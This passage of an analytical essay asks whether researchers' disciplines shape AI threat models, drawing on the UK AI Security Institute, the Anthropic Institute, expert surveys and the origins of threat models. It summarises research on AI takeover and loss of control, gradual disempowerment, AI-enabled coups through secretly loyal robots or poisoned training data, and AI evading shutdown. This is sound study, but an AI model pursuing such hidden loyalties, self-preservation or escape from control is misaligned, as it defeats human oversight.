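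The institute is known for testing chatbots on cyberattacks and anthrax, but *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, also has a section called Societal Resilience, described as new for that year. It covers dangers such as people relying too heavily on AI, markets becoming unstable because AI agents interact, and labour market changes that threaten the economy. The institute added this section within three months of supposedly narrowing its focus towards national security.

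Little of this has appeared on the blog yet. Ten of the 41 posts from 2026 have "cyber" in the title, and one is about work. That post describes a pilot study that the institute ran with a new government unit on the future of work to measure how much AI increases workers' productivity. The government's interest may have been the main reason for the study. Beaumont (2025) reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that a partnership with Google DeepMind will include research on AI and economic activity.

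### Different teams with the same employer

The UK institute's agenda describes several teams in enough detail to compare them. The teams have the same employer, funder and general remit, so these cannot explain the differences between them.

| Team | Dangers it studies | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Misuse | AI that helps people attack computer systems | More than 80 automated tests; cyber experts who question the model |
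| Autonomous Systems | AI that evades human control | Diagrams of how accidents happen, adapted from nuclear and aviation safety; tests in simulated environments |
| Human Influence | Persuasion, emotional dependence on chatbots, and steering that people don't notice | Experiments with human participants; surveys |
| Societal Resilience | Overreliance, market instability, changes in the labour market | Data on how people use AI; interviews, case studies and field observation |

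The Human Influence team studies how someone who grows attached to a chatbot may become easier to manipulate, even if every message looks harmless. This danger would be hard to find by testing a model alone. In 2025 the institute published a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants. Its use of human participants fits the methods preferred by the sociotechnical researchers whom Bo and colleagues surveyed.

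The AI Security Institute chose each team's subject first and then recruited people to study it. In a 2026 advert for its Human Influence team, the institute required experience of running human experiments but was open to computer scientists and machine learning researchers as well as psychologists and cognitive scientists. If a computer scientist with that experience can do the job as well as a psychologist, counting staff by degree would miss the experience that matters for the work.

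Some of the team's research also supports threat models that came from elsewhere. In one study, people and chatbots play a game in which one player tries to work out whether another is lying about their gender. The agenda justifies the study partly on the grounds that the ability to deceive and manipulate people could contribute to loss of control. As in Irving and Askell's plan, experiments on people can help answer a question about machines.

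A team can also adopt another field's methods without hiring people from that field. The Autonomous Systems team uses fault trees, which nuclear and aviation engineers draw to work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. It is unclear from the agenda whether a nuclear engineer brought the method to the team or a computer scientist read about it.

The evidence that disciplines affect how well an institution understands a danger is stronger than the evidence that they affect which danger it chooses to study. In early 2026 the institute advertised jobs in a new team to study how AI agents could cause harm. The advert, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, describes risk models for loss of control as "far less developed" than those for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons. Computer security experts and weapons specialists had spent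 decades working on attacks before AI could help with them, but nobody has comparable experience of losing control of an AI system. The institute had already decided that this threat was important, and it sought help from the national security community on the reasonable assumption that people who model other threats could improve its models of this one.

The same could soon happen with biology. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a national AI biosecurity laboratory, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The laboratory will presumably hire biologists.

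### Economists inside an AI company

In March 2026, Anthropic combined three of its research teams into the Anthropic Institute. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what AI systems can do, another team studies how people use AI, and the third studies AI's effects on the economy. Anthropic describes the staff as machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists.

At least one of the Anthropic Institute's founding hires will study a subject close to his own discipline. Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) reports that Anton Korinek, an economics professor at the University of Virginia, joined to study how advanced AI could change economic activity. Matt Botvinick, who will lead work on AI and the rule of law, is harder to classify. He was a fellow at Yale Law School when he joined, but few people would have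 predicted his subject from his earlier job as a senior director of research at Google DeepMind.

Together with the UK institute's new agenda, this is the largest visible change since the period that Delaney and colleagues studied. An AI company now employs both economists who study jobs and people who attack its models to find dangerous abilities. If the weak claim about disciplines is right, the two groups will produce different threat models, and their assigned subjects suggest that they will. But Anthropic hired Korinek to study the economy, much as the director in the hypothetical example might have hired economists to study wages, so the match between discipline and subject is weak evidence about the effect of training. A better test would be to ask the company's economists to choose between studying unemployment and studying loss of control.

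Commercial interest could push this research in either direction. A company that sells AI to employers benefits from knowing how they use it and gains some credibility by publishing bad news about jobs, but it also has a reason to avoid conclusions that would lead governments to restrict its products. Anthropic promises to report candidly, but only its record over several years can show whether it does.

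The company says that its institute can use information available only to the builders of the most advanced systems, which gives the institute's economists an advantage that their discipline could not give them elsewhere. METR and the UK institute depend on companies for access to unreleased models, and METR also uses large amounts of free computing on those models. In April 2026 the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

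Such access makes some dangers much easier to study than others. An outside evaluator with a new model can find out within days whether the model can break into a computer network. A researcher who wants to know whether the same model is replacing junior accountants needs months or years of records from its users or their employers. The UK institute says it has privileged access to companies' development methods, but the New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how leading models are trained. Neither account mentions records of what people do with the models at work. An economist at the UK institute would therefore have to collect evidence that an economist at Anthropic might already have, and so might reasonably choose to study something else.

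## Different professions asked the same questions about AI risk

Surveys get around such differences in access to data by asking people in different professions the same questions, as the medical panels did. They measure what people believe, which can differ from what they would choose to study, but an institution whose staff all think a danger is negligible is unlikely to spend much on it.

### Nuclear waste and modified crops

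In *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) compared the views of 1,011 American scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and they objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who had not consented. Regardless of field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw greater nuclear risks than did business consultants and scientists at federal organisations or private laboratories.

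These differences were statistically significant, but in a sample this large even a small difference can be. The 1,011 scientists appear to be the members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science whom Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed in Colorado and New Mexico for *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*. They rated risks on a five-point scale, and their ratings of nuclear energy production had a standard deviation of about 0.9. If a third of them were life scientists, a gap of 0.12 points between fields would have been significant. Scientists as a whole rated the risks 0.7 to 0.9 points less severe than the public did, so the gap between fields could have been much smaller than the gap between scientists and the public. Sex did not fully account for the gap between fields, since *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* reports that women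 saw greater nuclear risks than men and that this effect and the effect of field added together.

Values may explain part of the difference between fields. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, surveyed 872 staff of US national laboratories and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long campaigned on nuclear safety. They asked how low doses of radiation affect the risk of cancer. Most of the laboratory staff (70%) and about half of the Union's members (48%) thought it most likely that there is a threshold below which the effects are minimal. Asked which relationship regulators should assume, about half of each group chose a more cautious one than they believed correct. Scientists with egalitarian values were more likely to shift furthest towards caution. Their field had only a slight effect in one of the two statistical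 models and none in the other. Training may still matter more than these models show, because if an education in biology makes people more egalitarian, a model that adjusts for egalitarianism will hide part of that education's effect.

The dispute over genetically modified (GM) crops shows a much sharper division. In *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops* (2007), Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues asked 62 Scandinavian scientists to sort 36 statements from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement, with a fixed number of places at each point on the scale. By grouping scientists who had sorted the statements in similar ways, they found two main perspectives. Scientists with the cautious perspective stressed that the crops' environmental effects were unpredictable, while those with the favourable one thought the crops useful and saw no unique risks in them. The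 table leaves out seven scientists from other fields.

| Scientists | Cautious | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologists, all publicly funded | 13 | 0 |
| Molecular biologists with public funding only | 7 | 7 |
| Molecular biologists with GM industry funding | 1 | 15 |
| Plant breeders at a conventional breeding company | 4 | 0 |
| Plant breeders at universities | 0 | 2 |

Among publicly funded scientists, half of the molecular biologists and none of the ecologists held the favourable view. Among industry-funded molecular biologists, the share was 94%. The difference between disciplines was therefore about as large as the difference between funding sources. The disciplines also differed among publicly funded university scientists doing basic research, where four of the six molecular biologists and none of the 11 ecologists were favourable.

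That is unusually good evidence that discipline matters even when people have similar jobs, but the sample of scientists was tiny and not random. It also can't show that studying ecology made anyone cautious. Kvakkestad and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with employers, who may have recruited scientists who already agreed with them or changed the scientists' minds after hiring them.

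### Economists and computer scientists on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the largest current comparison of this kind for AI. Its *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys. The panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and 1,400 members of the public. The experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people in the AI industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

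In the first three waves, the Forecasting Research Institute found only small differences between these groups' forecasts. If professional training strongly affected beliefs about AI, the forecasts should have differed clearly. AI industry leaders were far more optimistic than the panel, which suggests that running an AI company is associated with a bigger difference in outlook than having a degree in economics.

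Individual experts disagreed a good deal. According to Bazir, disagreement between them produced 51% of the variance in the forecasts, and the rest presumably reflects each expert's own uncertainty. Individuals can disagree widely even when the average views of their professions are close. In an invented example, economists give an event an average chance of 30%, computer scientists give it 40%, and forecasts within each profession have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the groups are equally large, profession accounts for only 6% of the variance between people.

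The panel could also have missed a real difference. With about 60 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, a gap would have to reach roughly 9 points to be statistically significant. Self-selection may matter more, and it can hide a difference between professions as well as create one. An economist who agrees to answer questions about AI every month for three years is probably more interested in the subject than most economists, and may already have absorbed many of computer scientists' views on it.

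The Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put questions about the economy to 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026 and compares their answers with those of 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy. It also includes 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public. The study separates the question of how far AI will advance from the question of how that advance would affect the economy, which helps to show where people disagree. Two people who expect different rates of economic growth may agree about economics and disagree only about how capable AI will become. Or they may expect the same AI systems but disagree about how quickly firms will use them, where an economist's training seems more likely to matter.

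Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026 LEAP repeated a question from its first wave for the first time. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040. Asking the same people again can show whether different professions respond alike to the same news, but not how their training affected them, because they had all completed it before they joined.

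Comparisons like these also depend on everyone answering the question that the results describe. The institute corrected its first report after a reader noticed that one question asked panellists to predict what the panel would later conclude about the speed of AI progress. The institute had reported the answers as the panellists' own probabilities. An economist who thought rapid progress was unlikely, but believed most other panellists expected it, might have given quite different answers to the two questions.

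### The 2022 tournament

The institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, now mainly of historical interest, produced the best-known gap between AI experts and other forecasters. From June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. According to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for extinction through nuclear weapons or biology, but the difference was much greater for AI.

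You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts both greatly underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that did occur. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

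The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about the Olympiad, at least. This is a reason to prefer their forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but only a weak reason to accept their estimates of extinction risk, because the two groups often agreed about the near future and still disagreed about the risk. The superforecasters' reputation doesn't settle which group is right about extinction either, because most of the evidence on this kind of forecasting comes from questions about geopolitics over two years or less, and nobody knows how well skill at such questions carries over to forecasts about 2100.

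### Whether unfamiliarity explains the gap

After the tournament, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants, possibly including some of the AI experts, had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction. If so, the gap would come from a difference in knowledge, and a few seminars might close it.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who work on machine learning, and found that many AI researchers were unfamiliar with these arguments. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% of respondents knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than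 their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

The table shows average agreement with four of the survey's statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
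| Advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers, while safety researchers differed greatly from both groups on the first two statements. But every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, so the averages probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. The response rate was about 10%, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

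Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Some of that correlation may also exist because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. And since the most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning, a sceptic could argue that concern comes from unfamiliarity with how the systems work.

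Field also ran a small experiment, which avoids this ambiguity. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither catastrophe nor human-level AI. The warnings had no clear effect on people's views. However, only 87 participants remained by that stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and five minutes of reading can't be expected to influence people as much as a degree.

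### Two months of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues exposed people to opposing views for much longer. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, with 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

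The sceptics' median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited government and public responses to recent AI systems, not the sceptics' arguments. Each side could describe the other's arguments well, so the disagreement was not mainly due to misunderstanding.

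Disagreement about the next few years didn't explain much either. The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

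Both groups also put the chance that AI would outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, which the median concerned participant expected by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents.

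These are differences in what people accept as evidence, much like the IPCC's disagreement over whether past climates could support a numerical estimate of sea-level rise. Training may well produce some of these differences. Superforecasters practise looking up how often similar things have happened, and there is no record of earlier encounters with superhuman AI. But the organisers recruited the two groups because they disagreed, and picked sceptics whose tournament forecasts were already very low. The study therefore shows how persistent a disagreement can be, but it can't be used to estimate how far the professions differ on average.

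Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in similar projects whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Training, choice of field and choice of danger

A gap between professions can arise in at least three ways. Training may change how people judge a risk. People may choose a field that suits what they already believe, as when someone who thinks nature is fragile studies ecology. Or people already in a field may come to fear a particular danger and then specialise in it, so that its experts are the people who feared it most.

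Specialisation alone can produce a very large gap in risk estimates. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 machine learning researchers, 100 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and the other 900 put it at 1%, for an average of 2.9%. Half of the worried researchers then move into AI safety, along with nine of the rest. The average estimate is now 17% among safety researchers and 2% among everyone else, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of only safety researchers, chosen because they know the subject best, would report nearly six times the average for the whole group, and a survey that excluded them would understate it.

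The evidence on AI fits this account better than the other two. Economists and computer scientists gave similar forecasts in LEAP, while safety researchers and other machine learning researchers differed widely in Field's survey, even though they often trained in the same field. The comparison is rough, because LEAP's early questions were mostly about AI's progress and effects on society, while Field asked about catastrophe. Some of the safety researchers' concern may also come from what they learn after they specialise.

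For nuclear waste and GM crops, choice of field is harder to rule out as an explanation for disagreement. An 18-year-old may choose biology over engineering because of broader attitudes to nature and technology that later affect their judgements about nuclear waste, though probably not because of nuclear waste itself. Researchers could separate this from the effect of training by questioning students when they enter a field and again when they leave. If future ecologists and molecular biologists already disagreed in their first week, their courses could not have caused that disagreement. None of these surveys followed people in this way.

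### Probabilities and lists

The participants in the adversarial collaboration assigned different probabilities to the same danger and also had different dangers in mind. The concerned group's final median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 150 times the sceptics'. Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being because of AI. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Part of the disagreement was therefore about timing and which outcomes to count, although the sceptics still thought disaster this century was far less likely.

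Among the scientists who judged GM crops, one group often felt strongly about a statement while the other was close to neutral. The groups seldom took opposite sides. The cautious group gave its highest rating to the claim that complex ecosystems make the risks unpredictable, and the favourable group rated it just below neutral. Asking them only for the probability of some specified damage would have missed most of this difference.

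Some of Field's respondents made a similar point in their own words. One thought the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI. This respondent saw the real danger as slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Another was more worried about companies that use AI unethically. Either could have agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, and anyone reading only the averages would have assumed they worried little about AI.

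Whoever writes the questions therefore has much influence over what the experts appear to fear. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, by the psychologist Paul Slovic, calls defining risk "an exercise in power", because a different definition can make a different solution rank first. LEAP's organisers have chosen a wide range of subjects. One wave covered AI's use in AI research, and the June 2026 wave included questions about whether AI will affect people's ability to make difficult decisions and form meaningful relationships. But a panellist whose main fear is missing from the questionnaire can't express it by giving a higher number to something else.

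Similar forecasts from economists and computer scientists therefore don't rule out a disciplinary blind spot. Both groups might give mass unemployment the same probability when asked about it, even if only the economists would have raised it themselves. A better test would have members of each profession list the dangers that worry them before seeing anyone else's list, and then rate every danger named.

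## Where newer AI threat models came from

The history of the AI debate is a rough substitute for such lists. Several threat models entered the debate late, and the people who proposed them usually wrote down what they had read. If training determines which dangers people notice, those models should have come from people with training that the early AI safety researchers lacked.

### Gradual disempowerment

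In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their societies without the moment of machine takeover found in most accounts of an AI catastrophe. They argue that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff will lose to firms that don't. Wages will shrink, and so will people's influence as customers. A government that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits will then have less reason to care what its citizens want.

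The obvious remedies can move the problem instead of solving it. For example, if the state pays everyone an income from the proceeds of AI, citizens will depend on a government that no longer depends on them. All of this can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

The point about taxes seems to belong to political science, and Kulveit and colleagues cite books on the growth of European states and on Arab states that live on oil income. Kulveit's own doctorate, however, is in physics, and he used to be a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), according to *Jan Kulveit*, a profile published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Nora Ammann, a co-author, has a background in complex systems, philosophy of science and political philosophy, according to Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann*. Two other co-authors, David Krueger and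 David Duvenaud, are machine learning researchers.

People in AI safety had also discussed much of the idea for years. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning would help people reach goals they can measure far more than goals they can't. Police could more easily use it to reduce reported crime, for instance by suppressing complaints, than to prevent crime. Companies and legislatures would also come to favor measurable goals, until human reasoning could no longer steer society. Christiano added that none of these concerns were novel. Kulveit commented on the essay at the time.

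Christiano described what would happen if researchers failed to build AI systems that try to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think that even if researchers succeeded, people could lose control because societies would no longer need them. That argument relies on ideas about labour, taxes and political power from outside AI safety, so another discipline did change the threat model, though apparently through books.

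In the 2019 comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman raised an objection that applies to both versions. He doubted that the slow stage would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, while people who had lost the power to repair it would soon lose nearly all control, including control of the armies. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that repairs may backfire, as with the state income, but this shows only how repair could fail.

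Andrew Critch came even closer to gradual disempowerment in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies let software manage them because rivals that do so are faster. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that doesn't need people and uses up the farmland and drinking water that people need. Critch tells the story three times, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether the banks automate too. The ending stays the same because competition drives the process no matter who takes each step, so fixing one company's AI would not be enough to prevent it.

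Critch's biography on the forum page *Andrew_Critch* lists mathematics, share trading and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. Critch writes of having "recently learned" that sociologists use the word "field" for a social space whose structure explains how people in it behave. This suggests that Critch had the idea before encountering the sociology. But Critch also thanks Thomas Krendl Gilbert for interdisciplinary feedback and help with the concept, so it may not have come entirely from Critch's own background.

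Kulveit and colleagues credit people with very different training for earlier versions of their argument.

| Year | Who | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Nick Bostrom (philosophy) | Evolution slowly erodes humanity's potential or its values |
| 2016 | Scott Alexander (psychiatry) | Automated companies form an economy of their own |
| 2018 | Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (economics) | Competition from AI makes basic necessities unaffordable |
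| 2023 | Andrew Critch (mathematics) and Stuart Russell (computer science) | Competition leads institutions to hand control to AI bit by bit |
| 2024 | Atoosa Kasirzadeh (philosophy) | Many smaller harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse |

A philosopher, a psychiatrist and two economists have all described similar scenarios, so the idea probably doesn't require any one kind of training. These were not independent discoveries, though. Critch cites Alexander, for example.

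Other researchers have since written about the threat. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, treats gradual scenarios as a new class and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part of the argument as a flowchart in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to live.

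### Many AI systems at once

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers of interacting AI systems into three failure modes. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, as when two self-driving cars follow different conventions about who yields. Agents with different goals may come into conflict, even if each does what its owner wants. And agents that ought to compete may collude, for example by keeping prices high.

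They add seven risk factors, such as private information, feedback loops and the way small errors spread through a network. Suppose, for example, that 50 agents work in a chain and each has an independent 1% chance of introducing an error that nobody corrects. The final result will be wrong about 40% of the time, even though each agent would look reliable when tested alone.

It is hard to say whether these ideas came from outside. Game theory began in mathematics and economics, but computer scientists have used it for decades. The 44 authors include many computer scientists, along with Kulveit, Kasirzadeh and a few people from more distant fields, such as Gillian Hadfield, who trained in law and economics. Jesse Clifton, one of the main contributors, worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where researchers on conflict and cooperation between AI systems have degrees in statistics, machine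 learning and physics.

Hammond and colleagues explain the neglect of these risks without blaming anyone's training. They point out that groups of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025, and that even a single agent posed many unsolved problems. They also cite two 2020 papers on the subject, one by Critch and Krueger and one by a group led by Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who set up FHI's governance team. Yet Delaney and colleagues, who collected AI company papers from 2022 to mid-2024, found none on dangers from interacting systems. People in the field had identified the danger years before its leading companies published technical work on it, so a failure to notice it can't explain the delay.

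### AI-enabled coups

In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, about how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Davidson explains the reasoning in a podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), and begins with coups that don't involve AI.

Davidson takes the logic of military coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most will join whichever side they expect to win. The plotters therefore have to convince everyone that they have already won. They capture a radio station, announce that the generals support them and occupy important buildings. If nobody objects, the claim looks true. A tenth of the army can succeed this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government, because soldiers can't safely ask one another what they think.

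In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on their power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader still needs willing officials and soldiers. Military rulers in Ghana once had to hand back power because too many people outside the military stopped cooperating.

AI could remove this need for cooperation. A leader who controlled the best AI systems could replace reluctant officials and eventually soldiers, and would have better strategic advice than any opponent. Davidson thinks it may currently be legal to program military robots to obey the head of state. Some robots might also be secretly loyal to a plotter. If 10% were, and the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% could be enough to seize power.

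Davidson has a master's degree in physics and philosophy and used to work at Open Philanthropy and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Lawfare's *Tom Davidson*. Hadshar was a project manager at FHI, according to Forethought's *Rose Hadshar*. Both backgrounds fit a long-standing interest in catastrophic risk, though neither suggests a theory of coups. The source of the political science is unusually clear because Davidson credits Singh's book. A political scientist on the team might still have helped by judging how well Singh's theory compares with rival theories.

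In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that the debate on AI and the economy already often focused on power becoming concentrated in a few hands. Davidson and colleagues added an account of how a particular group might take that power and which safeguards it would have to get past.

Part of their threat model has since become a machine learning problem. Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page lists a January 2026 paper on research to prevent catastrophic data poisoning. Data poisoning, or tampering with a model's training data, is one way to give the model a hidden loyalty. MATS also lists Davidson as a mentor. People with ordinary AI safety training can therefore work on a danger that an AI researcher used political science to describe.

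### Accidents and system safety

The clearest borrowing from another discipline concerns accidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, did much to develop system safety engineering, which treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers. Her best-known investigation, with Clark Turner, was of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between 1985 and 1987. An earlier machine contained some of the same software errors, but its hardware safety locks prevented overdoses, so nobody could have judged the danger from the software alone.

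Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI, including that reliable parts don't guarantee a safe system and that "operator error" usually results from the conditions in which operators work. On this view, an accident could begin with an accurate model. Suppose a hospital's warning system is right so often that nurses stop checking patients and managers cut staff. When it finally misses a case, nobody is there to notice, and testing the model alone would not have revealed that danger.

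Dobbe trained in electrical engineering and control, which is much closer to Leveson's subject than to the philosophy behind early AI safety. He and the computer scientist Deborah Raji had earlier used real incidents to argue that the vocabulary of AI safety was too narrow. But some people inside the field had been reading about accidents too. Critch points out that Dafoe's 2018 work alludes to "tightly coupled" systems, a term from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) for systems in which one failure quickly sets off others. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, recommended Perrow's idea for AI in 2019.

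Official acceptance has been partial. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) welcomes the International AI Safety Report's mention of system safety but criticizes the wider discussion for still treating safety as a technical matter. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites Leveson repeatedly, and its subtitle mentions the "unlearned lessons" of past disasters.

AI institutions have readily borrowed other parts of safety engineering. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Anna Katariina Wisakanto* describes work on adapting probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are, and reports that this work informed the European Union's code of practice for AI. The UK institute uses fault trees. But the lessons Dobbe takes from Leveson include that probabilistic methods can't guarantee safety and that chains of events can't capture a complex system. Hiring a safety engineer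 could therefore strengthen either approach, depending on the engineer's views, just as the US targeting offices might have hired a fire expert who thought firestorms were unpredictable.

Someone who fears extinction could also understand Dobbe's priorities and still reject them. Most of the accidents that system safety engineers study are far too small to end humanity, so values may explain the limited interest in system safety as well as training does.

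### A programme to bring in other fields

Ammann co-founded PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a programme that has tried to recruit researchers directly from the missing disciplines. The programme, which later became Principles of Intelligence, has run fellowships of about three months since 2022, and its fellows usually have a doctorate or are working on one. The call for its first winter fellowship, planned for Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, lists neuroscience, evolutionary biology, dynamical systems and philosophy among the fields it draws on.

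PIBBSS reports that experienced AI alignment researchers mentored its 2022 fellows. Their mentoring helps newcomers do useful work, but it also gives people already in the field a lot of influence over what counts as useful. Irving and Askell's plan for social scientists at OpenAI had the same arrangement.

Two of the results that PIBBSS chose for a funding appeal drew on physics and law. Shai and colleagues (2024) used computational mechanics, a theory from physics about what a system must remember to predict what comes next, and found a geometric representation of such predictions inside a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. Weil (2024) proposed using tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause, to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

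Both projects brought in knowledge that most machine learning researchers would not have had, but neither described a new way for AI to cause harm. Shai and colleagues worked on interpretability, already the largest topic in AI safety by one count, and Weil proposed a new remedy for a familiar danger. However, two projects chosen for an appeal can't represent everything the fellows did, and the organisers may have picked results that funders would recognise.

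The organisers have noticed a drift in the same direction. From late 2023, PIBBSS moved towards "more inside-view driven research directions". In its review of the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS quotes a mentor who called one result "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", judging it by the standards of an established specialism. PIBBSS also promises a better balance of research directions in future, since variety is usually the programme's strength. The 2025 call added a track on cooperation between AI systems, one of the subjects that Hammond and colleagues considered neglected.

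The money came from a funder already central to the field. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* records that Open Philanthropy recommended three grants worth $1,686,290 in April 2025. Open Philanthropy had made an earlier grant of $239,000 for the same purpose, to support research on parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. That purpose suits a neuroscientist better than a historian of labour law, so it partly determined which outsiders would be chosen before anyone applied.

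PIBBSS is hard to compare with MATS, the natural choice for a comparison, because the two programmes overlap. Kulveit has mentored fellows at both, and MATS also lists Ammann as a mentor. MATS also extends beyond machine learning to strategy, policy and the welfare of AI systems. A fair test would give readers project descriptions from both programmes, with names removed, and ask them to identify the danger each project addresses. If PIBBSS fellows used different methods but studied the same dangers, recruiting from other fields would seem to be a way to improve research on an existing agenda. If they studied different dangers, the reason might still be the applicants' interests rather than their degrees.

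### Whether insiders would have found these dangers anyway

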